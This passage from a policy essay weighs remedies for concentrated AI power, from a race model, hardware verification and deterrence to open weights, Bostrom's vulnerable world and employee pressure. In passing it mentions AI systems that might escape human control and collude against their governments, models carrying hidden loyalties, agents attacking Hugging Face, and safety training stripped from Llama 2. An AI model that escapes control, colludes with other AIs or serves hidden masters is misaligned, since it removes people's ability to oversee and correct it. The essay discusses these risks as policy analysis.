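| Interoperability | A supplier's power over customers who would find it costly to leave | Power over people who aren't customers |
| Public computing | The companies' power over what independent researchers can study | The companies' lead in building the largest models |

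Merger control directly addresses common agency, but companies can get round it. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of a start-up called Inflection and paid to license its technology, without buying the company. Partial ownership raises a similar problem. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Google has invested in Anthropic, a competitor.

A company that both rents out computers and builds models has a reason to give its own developers the scarce chips first. Separating the two businesses would remove that reason. In 1906, the US Congress imposed a similar separation when it barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Separation can raise costs, however, because a company that runs both businesses can often coordinate them more cheaply.

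Interoperability means that one company's system can work with another's, so that customers can move their data and tools. Suppose a hospital group pays $10 million a year for an AI system and would have to spend $6 million to switch to an equally good one. Its supplier could raise the price by almost $6 million for a year before the group would save money by switching. If common standards reduced the switching cost to $1 million, the most the supplier could add would fall to just under $1 million.

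Publicly funded computing would help universities check what developers claim about their models. Marciniak argues that researchers without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge those claims. A university needs enough computing to test a frontier model and the developer's permission to examine its internal workings, but it doesn't need to build one itself.

The most encouraging precedent is the 1956 settlement in which the US government forced the telephone monopoly AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Corrigan reports that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, and that AT&T had kept the answering machine off the market to protect its business. The monopoly had also paid for the Bell Labs research that produced many of those patents. Some competition encourages companies to innovate, but too much can leave them without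 the profits to fund research.

None of these remedies would let anyone stop a training run. Marciniak considers competition enforcement necessary but insufficient, and also wants transparency, a say for workers and effective ways to challenge decisions. Remedies that help more companies reach the frontier are also in tension with safety, because they increase the number of companies that can act alone.

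### A race between two developers

A simple model shows why two developers might both neglect safety even if both would prefer to be careful. Suppose they compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. If they take equal care, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is careless, its chance rises to 90%. A careful winner causes no disaster, but a careless winner has a 10% chance of causing one, in which case each developer loses 200.

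The first number in each cell is A's expected payoff and the second is B's. If both developers are careful, each has an expected payoff of 50. If both cut corners, each has an even chance of the prize but a 10% chance of losing 200, which lowers the expected payoff to 30. If only one cuts corners, the chance of disaster is 9%, so the expected payoff is 90 − 18 = 72 for the one cutting corners and 10 − 18 = −8 for the careful one.

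| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | −8, 72 |
| A cuts corners | 72, −8 | 30, 30 |

Whatever B does, A does better by cutting corners, and the same is true of B. So both cut corners and end up with 30 when they could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The table leaves out everyone else who would suffer in a disaster.

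Even if developers feared disaster more, they could still race if they didn't trust each other. Suppose each developer would lose 1,000 in a disaster. Cutting corners alone now brings an expected payoff of 0, so a developer that trusts its rival to be careful will be careful too. But if it expects the rival to cut corners, it can expect −50 by doing the same and −80 by being careful. Its own caution would reduce the chance of disaster only from 10% to 9%, and it would almost certainly lose the race. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge is close to this reasoning.

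Going back to the original numbers, several changes could make caution stable:

- An outside authority could punish carelessness. An expected penalty above 22 removes the temptation to cheat on a careful rival, and one above 38 makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine has to be above 76.
- Cutting corners could save less time. If it raised the chance of winning only to 60%, a developer that cheated on a careful rival could expect 48, which is less than the 50 it gets from caution.
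- The winner could share the prize. If the winner received 60 and the loser 40, cheating on a careful rival would bring only 40.
- Each developer could promise to be careful as long as the other is. This works if each can see what the other is doing and respond before the race is over, because a cheat can then expect something closer to 30 than to 72.

With the second and third changes, caution is stable only if each developer expects the other to be careful. The fourth change depends on verification, but companies and governments don't want to show competitors how they train their models. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore propose building verification into the hardware. A tamper-proof case would hold each AI chip and a second processor that monitors what goes in and out of the chip. The processor could certify that a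 developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. The chips' owners could also set it to block larger training runs.

The idea still needs a lot of engineering because the case would have to withstand tampering by a major government. It also can't account for chips that lack the device.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a more general race and found that the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A developer that discovers its rival is just behind has a reason to take more risks. Verification therefore helps most when it reveals a rival's precautions but as little as possible about its progress.

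### A closer race leaves less time

If a leading company is too powerful, an obvious answer is to keep several others always at its level. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) fears that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company a few months ahead could develop systems that neither its rivals nor the government could resist. Police and soldiers might then depend on that company's AI to protect them from the same company's AI.

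But she points out that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. A developer with a six-month lead can spend five months testing its model and still finish first. With a two-week lead, the same testing would put it far behind. She also doubts that anyone could make the race so even. A long lead gives a developer time to be cautious but doesn't make caution likely, since the developer might use that time to get further ahead.

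Cotra is more interested in two other rules, both of which an outsider would need to verify. The first would require a company to offer for sale any model it uses internally, so it couldn't keep the most powerful systems for itself. The second would require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly change that.

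The first rule conflicts with keeping dangerous models off the market. A company with a model that could design a virus would have to either sell it or stop using it, even for defensive research. An exception for dangerous models would cover many of the most powerful ones. The second rule avoids this problem, but it depends on whether a hidden loyalty can be detected in a trained model and whether laws cover what the model might do. It also limits what a leading company can do with its lead without requiring anyone else to catch up.

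### Deterrence between states

Rival states can sabotage each other, which rival companies can't legally do. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, built a strategy on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state racing to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore have good reason to stop the project before it was finished.

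"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could covertly sabotage the model's training, then openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre or its power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. If each side knows that the other can do this, neither has much reason to make the bid. The threat serves the same purpose as the penalty in the two-developer race, except that a rival imposes it.

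The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which states threaten to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, so they have to notice the bid and act in time.

Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites can detect a large data centre but not a better algorithm running inside it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American observers with a model that rivalled OpenAI's best at a much lower reported cost. A state that judged progress by counting chips could miss a breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack it.

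False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival makes a real bid, and that intelligence agencies would detect it 90% of the time but also raise a false alarm in 5% of years without a bid. About 73% of alarms would then be false, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a harmless project.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that states could detect a rival's project through espionage as well as satellites, because spies can read a company's internal messages or recruit its employees, and a project that automated AI research would need a lot of computing power and many people. They accept that states have not agreed exactly what would justify an attack, but think that talks could clarify the threshold and that deterrence can work without a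 perfectly precise one. The original strategy also proposed inspections and a clear ladder of responses to make a small act of sabotage less likely to lead to war.

The reply is convincing for a project that employs thousands of people in known buildings. It is weaker if the decisive step is an algorithm that a small team can test in a few weeks on computers it already has. States could draw the line earlier to gain time, but then a larger number of harmless projects would cross it.

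Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that even a successful attack might only delay a project, and that the victim could retaliate or rebuild somewhere better protected. Defenders of MAIM answer that powerful states will try to stop a rival from becoming dominant whatever anyone recommends, so it is better to make the threat explicit and manage it. That is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it doesn't show that the sabotage would work.

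Petrie and colleagues also expect that fear of a runaway lead could provoke military action. They suggest that the leading state could reduce this fear by putting its model on sealed chips that its rival controls. The rival could use the model privately but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader couldn't take the model back. This version of sharing the prize would require the leader to give away part of its advantage while it still had one, and it would help only the states included in the bargain. A country with no model to share and no means of disabling a data centre abroad would still depend on the others to keep the peace.

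## Wide access to the technology, or a single holder

Rival developers and rival states restrain one another, and everyone else depends on how that contest goes. One proposal for changing this is to spread the technology widely, and the opposite proposal is to give it to a single careful holder.

### Buterin's balance of power

Vitalik Buterin's essay *Balance of power* (December 2025) argues for spreading the technology widely. He fears big business, big government and the big mob. A company can trap its customers, a government can jail its critics, and a mob can ruin someone it has misjudged. He wants to make it hard for any of them to dominate, because strengthening one to restrain the others would make that one the threat.

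In the past, he argues, two things stopped the strongest from getting ever further ahead of everyone else. Large organisations were slow and quarrelsome, and their knowledge leaked out as employees changed jobs and competitors took products apart. Automation now lets a few people run a large organisation, so size is less of a handicap. Makers can also distribute many products worldwide without revealing the knowledge behind them.

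A farmer who bought a steel plough in 1850 could mend it, copy it or improve it. A hospital that rents an AI model over the internet sees only the answers. The developer can sell to every hospital in the world without any of them learning how to alter the model or build another. Use of the technology spreads, but control of it does not. Buterin's remedies are meant to spread control as well:

- Standards. The European Union made phone makers adopt a common charging socket, so a customer can change brands and keep the charger. Common formats for data and tools would do the same for AI.
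- Limits on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to work for a competitor. Without them, skills move when people do.
- Copyleft. This is a kind of software licence that lets anyone use and change a program, as long as they share any version they distribute on the same terms.
- A tax on proprietary products. The rate would fall as a company shared more of its technology, and a company that shared everything would pay nothing.
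- Unauthorised interoperability. Outsiders could build products that work with a company's own without its permission, as makers of cheap printer cartridges do.

The tax would lead developers to publish only their less valuable secrets. If it took 5% of a developer's $50 billion in annual sales, publishing everything would save the developer $2.5 billion a year, so the developer would still keep any secret worth more than that. Publishing also spreads technology much faster than job changes do, because a published model reaches everyone at once, including people who want it for an attack, while an engineer who changes jobs takes her skills to one new employer. Unless the law made an exception, the tax would reward publishing a dangerous model as much as a harmless one.

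### The case for open weights

Publishing a model's weights spreads control further than anything else AI companies now do. The hospitals that depend on one developer could run a copy on their own machines and keep using it if the developer raised its price or cut them off. Patients' records would never have to leave the building. In Pettit's terms, the developer would lose its standby control. Researchers could study the model without asking permission, and a small country could adapt it to a language that no foreign company finds profitable.

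Someone who has a model's weights can't necessarily build the next model, which takes training data, expertise and a lot of money. Running the largest open models also takes servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A hospital chain could afford them, but most households couldn't, so for most people open weights mean a wider choice of companies to rent a model from.

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200. Defenders of open weights reply that the danger of publishing a model depends on what an attacker could already do without it. If a search engine or a competitor's product offers the same help, publication adds little danger. The US Commerce Department took a similar view in July 2024. It found too little evidence to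 justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government keep watch for new dangers. That was a reasonable judgement about the models of 2024, but each more capable model needs a new assessment.

### Defence before attack

Spreading a technology is safer when defending is easier than attacking. In *d/acc* (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), Buterin (2025) proposes making defence easier by speeding up protective technologies ahead of destructive ones. He also favours technologies that don't need a central authority. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, quotes Buterin's complaint that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best.

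The programme covers physical, biological, cyber and information defence. In biology, Buterin imagines a city facing a new pandemic in 2042. Filters clean the air in most buildings, pocket devices detect the virus, and enough people wear masks or stay at home to stop the spread. If each patient would otherwise infect three people, filters that halve transmission would reduce that to 1.5. If 60% of people also take precautions that cut their own share of transmission by 60%, the figure falls to 0.96. The outbreak then shrinks without a lockdown, and no single measure has to be very effective.

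Buterin defends each part of the programme by describing what would happen without it. If people decentralise but neglect defence, they can be attacked until someone offers protection and stays on as ruler. If they build defences but centralise control, whoever holds control may be the danger. His examples are government-funded virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic, though its origin is still in dispute, and the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. If they try to stop technology altogether, whoever cheats will get ahead.

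He takes seriously the objection that dangerous AI may arrive before the defences do, and he suggests two ways to gain time. One is to hold users liable for the harm that AI causes, along with the companies that build or supply the model, which have more money. He would also consider holding owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment, which would give every power company and laboratory a reason to secure its machines.

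The other proposal is a hardware switch that would stop industrial AI chips from working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. The aim would be to cut the world's AI computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

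This is a surprising proposal from an opponent of central authority, but it would let the three bodies stop everyone's chips without being able to use them. But any one body could cause a needless shutdown. If each had a 1% chance a year of wrongly refusing to sign, the chance of a shutdown would be about 3% a year. Buterin calls both measures temporary, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

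### Renting what the companies keep

Cotra's rule that a company must sell any model it uses internally would also widen access, but only to using the models. She argues that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI-driven fraud, propaganda and drones, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and that a company that kept its best system to itself would leave them without an equal defence.

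The rule would need more detail to work. A company could technically obey it while charging a million dollars an hour, or while selling 1% of its computing time and keeping the rest. The law could require the company to sell outsiders at least as much time as it uses itself, at a price tied to its costs. Buterin's distinction shows another limit, since customers could use the model but not inspect or change it. If the model secretly served the developer, selling access more widely would increase the developer's influence.

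Cotra has a related worry about relying on AI for defence at all. Companies are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries could share a tendency to escape human control, and might then cooperate against both governments. Wide access to a technology protects people from its owners, but not from a fault that every copy shares.

### The vulnerable world

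All of this assumes that people can survive the misuse of whatever they spread. Bostrom questions that assumption in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

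His example is an imaginary history of the atom bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his version, anyone could make one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Banning the research would arouse curiosity, and scientists in other countries would discover the secret anyway. Confiscating all the glass would take years. The few people who wanted to destroy a city, even if it killed them, would be able to do it.

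Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual". His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop every individual, no world authority can make states cooperate, and people have widely varied motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of its economic output for over a decade.

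Suppose each holder of a technology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. If the holders act independently, the formula from the unilateralist's curse gives the chance that at least one does so.

| Holders | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | 99.995% |

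Each holder is extremely trustworthy by ordinary standards, but with a million holders, a catastrophe within ten years is almost certain. Unlike in the unilateralist's curse, the person who acts may intend the harm.

Making people kinder would reduce the risk only modestly when we don't know how many attackers a catastrophe would take. If exactly a million people held a technology and each had a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it in a given year, halving that chance would cut the yearly risk from 63% to 39%. But nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be. If the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere across four powers of ten, halving the number of attackers would make a difference in only about 8% of that range, measured on a logarithmic scale. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would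 lower this kind of risk by 5% or 10%.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, and thinks only that nobody should be confident it is false. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks scientists will probably discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that let an ordinary person do catastrophic damage. He admits that this is partly an intuition, and that people trained in other fields often don't share it. He adds that whether a recipe is ruinous can depend on existing defences, since a virus that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is immune. That supports Buterin's plan to build defences first. But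 Nielsen also thinks some recipes may have no defence, and the only protection against those would be not to develop them.

Bostrom's argument also doesn't always favour fewer holders. He describes a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first. Two states with such a weapon could be enough for disaster, so cutting the number of holders from ten to two might not help.

### Who the single holder would be

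The most ambitious candidate is a world authority. Bostrom argues that a general defence against black balls would need both strong global governance and police who could stop almost any crime before it happened. As an illustration of what that might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that software monitors continuously. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. He doesn't recommend it, and he declines to judge whether the benefits of such powers would outweigh their dangers.

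Governments have considered a world authority before. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working. Under a similar plan for AI, every other country would have to trust whoever was ahead when the plan began.

A more modest proposal is one international project, run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, tentatively calls this the most desirable feasible option in *An international project to develop AGI*, though it has reservations about bureaucracy and concentrated power. A companion piece, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, compares the project with three alternatives.

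| Alternative | Possible advantages of the international project | Possible disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US alone | Less pressure to develop dangerous military uses | More bureaucracy, and more participants who could leak secrets |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing, more time to deal with risks, better security | More concentrated power and less innovation |
| A project led by the United Nations | More feasible, with fewer concessions to authoritarian states | Less legitimate, and less likely to include China |

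Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests Intelsat, a body that several countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, as a precedent. The American member began with 61% of the shares, which made joining acceptable to the country with the best technology, and other members shared in the ownership and the service. But satellites had much less military importance than very advanced AI would. Forethought acknowledges this and doesn't claim that an international project is necessarily the right approach.

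The remaining candidate is one trusted developer. OpenAI came close to this idea in its 2018 charter, where it promised that if a careful project with good values was near to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Relying on one developer would need no treaty, but the developers would have to agree on which of them to trust.

### Attack and defence in computing

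The danger of wide access depends on what share of attacks the defences can stop. If they stopped 99%, a million holders would pose a yearly risk of 1% instead of 63%. To make a million holders as safe as ten, the defences would have to stop 99.999%.

Some results in computer security are encouraging. In August 2025 the US military research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software. Together the finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task, which even a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program could afford.

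Attackers have improved as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Cotra wrote that by June 2026 AI could find so many flaws in important software that developers needed AI to repair them fast enough. Anthropic had responded to that problem in April by giving its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected companies and software maintainers before any general release.

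Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair can protect every copy of a program. But a repair helps only those who install it. The WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England in May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a repair for the flaw it exploited.

If an attacker needs 10 days after a repair is released to work out how to exploit the flaw, and a hospital takes 30 days to install the repair, the hospital is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days. Installing repairs overnight would avoid the problem, but hospitals are held back mostly by old equipment and too few technicians. So defence in computing can probably keep up with attack where someone pays for it, and wide access to AI would help small defenders most if they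 got it before attackers did.

### Attack and defence in biology

Defences against a new virus can take months or years to put in place. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, and much of the world waited longer. Air filters work even against viruses that nobody has identified, but fitting them in most buildings would take years.

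Attackers face delays too, because someone has to do the laboratory work. In the 1990s the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons but caused no mass casualties with them. Nielsen thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop now.

The evidence on whether AI helps people make viruses is mixed. In April 2025 researchers from SecureBio and elsewhere reported that an OpenAI model had correctly answered 44% of difficult practical questions in virology, while expert virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities. But good answers don't necessarily make someone good at laboratory work. A randomised trial by the research group Active Site, published in February 2026, gave 153 novices a series of tasks modelled on producing a virus in a laboratory. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared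 with 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with AI did somewhat better on several individual steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it's weak evidence about newer ones.

Companies that make DNA can also stop an attack, and many check whether an order resembles something dangerous. In October 2025 Microsoft scientists and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. If the misses were random, someone who ordered 30 such designs would still have about a 60% chance of getting at least one through, although the 29 or so flagged orders ought to attract attention.

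The case for restricting access is strongest in biology. A model that finds software flaws also helps people repair them, sometimes within hours. A model that gave a novice reliable practical help with making a virus might also help vaccine researchers, but the vaccine would arrive months after the virus. There is no clear evidence that any open model gives that much help yet, but nobody could withdraw one that did.

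### Who could correct a single holder

A single holder would avoid both a race between developers and the risk that one of many people able to act alone does something harmful. But it would have no equal to tell it when it was wrong. Bostrom himself warns that a world government would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured that government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

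The Manhattan Project shows that the purpose of a guarded project can change, and that even sincere founders can have no say over what it does later. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first. They kept working after Germany's defeat, and the United States used the bomb on Japan. Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project, argued for a demonstration over an uninhabited area instead. Bostrom notes that many of the scientists later favoured international control, but by then they had no control over nuclear policy.

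The American nuclear monopoly also lasted only four years. Spies helped the Soviet Union, but Bostrom writes that it would have built a bomb within another year or two without them. A single holder of advanced AI would face the same problem, and might have to watch or sabotage everyone else to remain the only one. Its power to police others would then also be unchecked.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that a sole ruler with extremely capable AI advisers would work out what is good and do it, as many readers of its drafts hoped. People who begin with different values may end up further apart after long reflection, even if none of them makes a factual mistake. A ruler might also have no interest in acting on the results of that reflection.

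Outside pressure has often improved people's behaviour. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many groups won better treatment by protesting or going on strike. A ruler who no longer needed anyone's labour or approval would feel none of this pressure.

Nielsen raises a puzzle that favours the optimists. Apple, Google and Microsoft know more about him than the Stasi knew about East Germans, yet they haven't behaved like the Stasi. The usual explanations are that companies can't imprison anyone and that customers can leave, but these don't fully satisfy him. However, none of the three was ever a sole holder. Each faced competitors, courts and a free press, so their record is little evidence of how any of them would behave without those checks.

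An abusive holder is also hard to remove. Suppose a single project has a 1% chance each year of falling to someone who uses it to rule permanently. The risk over a century is then 63%, the same as the yearly risk from a million holders in the earlier example. If a single holder is needed for only ten years, the risk is about 10%, but someone would then have to make it give up the power. *Should there be just one western AGI project* (a forum essay) tentatively concludes that centralising development is probably worse on balance, because of the risk from concentrated power. It recommends working on safeguards that would help whether there is one project or several.

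### Between open and closed

Most proposals fall between publishing everything and trusting one holder. In the most common one, a developer sells access over the internet but keeps the model's weights private. The developer can then watch for attacks, close accounts and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Anthropic noticed the 2025 hacking campaign and closed the accounts, but only after the hackers had broken into some of their targets.

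This arrangement leaves the hospitals as dependent as before. A law could require a developer to give a year's notice before cutting off an essential service and to offer similar customers the same terms. An independent custodian could also keep a copy of the model's weights and, if the developer broke those rules, let existing customers keep using the model through another supplier. These measures would give customers some protection from the developer without anyone publishing the model.

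Developers could also publish weights after a delay. Open models usually trail the best closed ones, so governments already get some warning of what the public will soon be able to run. If defenders needed six months to fix the flaws a new model could find, publishing the model after a year would leave a reasonable margin. For a model that could help someone make a virus, developers might have to wait until better defences were in place.

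Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed documents about biological threats from a model's training data. This hardly affected the model's other abilities, and further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of such material did not fully restore the missing knowledge. But the model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with a question, so the method protects best against people who don't know where to find such information.

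Bostrom suggests controlling the equipment in some cases. For example, governments could let a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Researchers could still get their DNA, but a person with an open model would need one of these companies to accept their order. This works only while making DNA at home remains difficult.

For the few models that are too dangerous to sell openly but too useful to withhold, a government could license a limited number of users. If each of a thousand laboratories had a one-in-a-million chance of misusing a model in a given year, the total risk would be about 0.1% a year. Background checks that made misuse ten times less likely would reduce it to about 0.01%. But if the developer were allowed to choose the laboratories, it could leave out its critics.

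## Workers, users and voters

Developers of frontier models need work, information, money and political permission from people who will never run such a model of their own. If enough of those people withhold any one of these at the same time, they may be able to restrain a developer without matching its technology.

### The other side of the market

In the central chapter of *American Capitalism* (1952), reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that giant firms are restrained by the "countervailing power" of those who sell to them or buy from them. Economists used to look for this restraint among a firm's competitors, since a shop that overcharges loses customers to the shop next door. Galbraith argued that competition no longer worked well in industries with a few giant firms, which preferred not to compete on price. He expected countervailing power to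 appear by itself, because people who deal with a powerful firm need protection from it and, if they organise, can also take a share of its extra profit.

Galbraith's clearest example was steel. In the early 1920s American steelworkers worked a 72-hour week, with a 24-hour shift every fortnight. A customer who thought steel was too expensive could buy it elsewhere or go without, but a worker needed a job and usually couldn't move. Galbraith thought the steel companies deserved more credit for the steelworkers' union than its organisers did, because the companies' power made it necessary and their profits made it worth having. He found strong unions where there were strong companies, as in cars and rubber, and almost none on farms.

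Large retailers did the same for shoppers. A food chain could make its own goods, or offer to buy from only one supplier in return for a lower price. More often it kept a manufacturer unsure whether it would get the next order.

Galbraith also listed cases where the theory fails. Car and oil companies controlled distribution all the way to the consumer, so they didn't face strong retailers. Countervailing power also fails when demand exceeds supply, because a seller with a queue of customers doesn't need to please any of them. Frontier developers sell directly to many of their users, and demand exceeds supply whenever they run short of computing power.

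The economist George Stigler objected in 1954 that two concentrated powers may simply divide the gains of a monopoly. Suppose a carmaker with no serious rival charges $1,000 more per car than it could under competition, and its union wins $600 of that in higher wages. Power inside the company is better balanced, but the buyer still pays the extra $1,000. The union also has a reason to help keep rivals out.

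The retailers Galbraith described passed their savings on because they had to compete with one another for shoppers. Without that competition, they could have kept the money. A counterbalancing power can therefore be strong enough to restrain a company without benefiting anyone else.

*Galbraith and Economic Power* (2024) describes how Galbraith's views shifted. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he gave more attention to the scientists and managers inside large companies, and he expected unions to keep declining as machines replaced manual workers. In his new introduction to *American Capitalism* (1993), he still called countervailing power the best answer to economic power. In 2001, he conceded that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

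### What employees can refuse

The scientists inside AI companies would be especially hard to replace. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not call for a slowdown yet. Peter Wildeford told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

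*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces a count showing that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff signed the letter, based on LinkedIn's figures for the size of each company. SpaceXAI was absent. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, so nearly a quarter were unwilling to be identified even with their bosses signing.

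Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could destroy humanity, thought the statement played down the danger. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean hacking, while many signatories meant human extinction. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate, and that fewer people would have signed a blunter statement.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, shaken by the Hugging Face attack, said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei's two essays on pacing followed in the autumn, but Congress had passed no law by early December. The statement may have made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down. But the signatories did not threaten to withhold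 anything, so it was not countervailing power in Galbraith's sense.

Employees have had mixed results when opposing their own management. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist the Pentagon's demands for looser limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Its staff had more success with their president, Greg Brockman, who had given $25 million to a political network that opposes strict AI regulation. He dropped a second gift of the same size after they protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Unlike dropping that gift, which cost OpenAI nothing, cancelling a training run could cost the company billions of dollars. Staff can also use their leverage to support a chief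 executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when they threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back.

Stigler's objection applies unusually strongly to these employees. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) predicts that many at OpenAI and Anthropic will soon be billionaires or worth tens of millions. Their wealth depends on the companies they would be restraining, but it also means they can afford to resign.

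If researchers at Anthropic alone went on strike, its competitors would gain. To avoid this, researchers at several companies could each pledge to stop work on a specified project once, say, a thousand others had made the same pledge, so nobody would have to go first. American labour law would protect them only weakly, because it covers strikes over pay and conditions much more clearly than strikes over what a company builds, and it doesn't cover managers, who include many of the most influential signatories.

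### Bargaining over information

Developers also need the articles, pictures, research and records that other people produce. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that these people should bargain as a group. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. Vincent, Prewitt and Li think AI will make this worse by making it much easier to extract value from other people's work.

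Suppose 1,000 newspapers have similar archives. A developer that already has 999 of them might pay only $10,000 for the last one, so newspapers that negotiate separately could get $10 million in total. If the whole collection is worth $500 million to the developer, newspapers that sell only as a group can ask for up to that amount.

Under the proposal, journalists, scientists, artists and ordinary users would entrust their information to intermediaries, which would negotiate on their behalf over payment and how the developer may use the information. For example, a group of patients could license their records for cancer research but forbid their use in setting insurance premiums.

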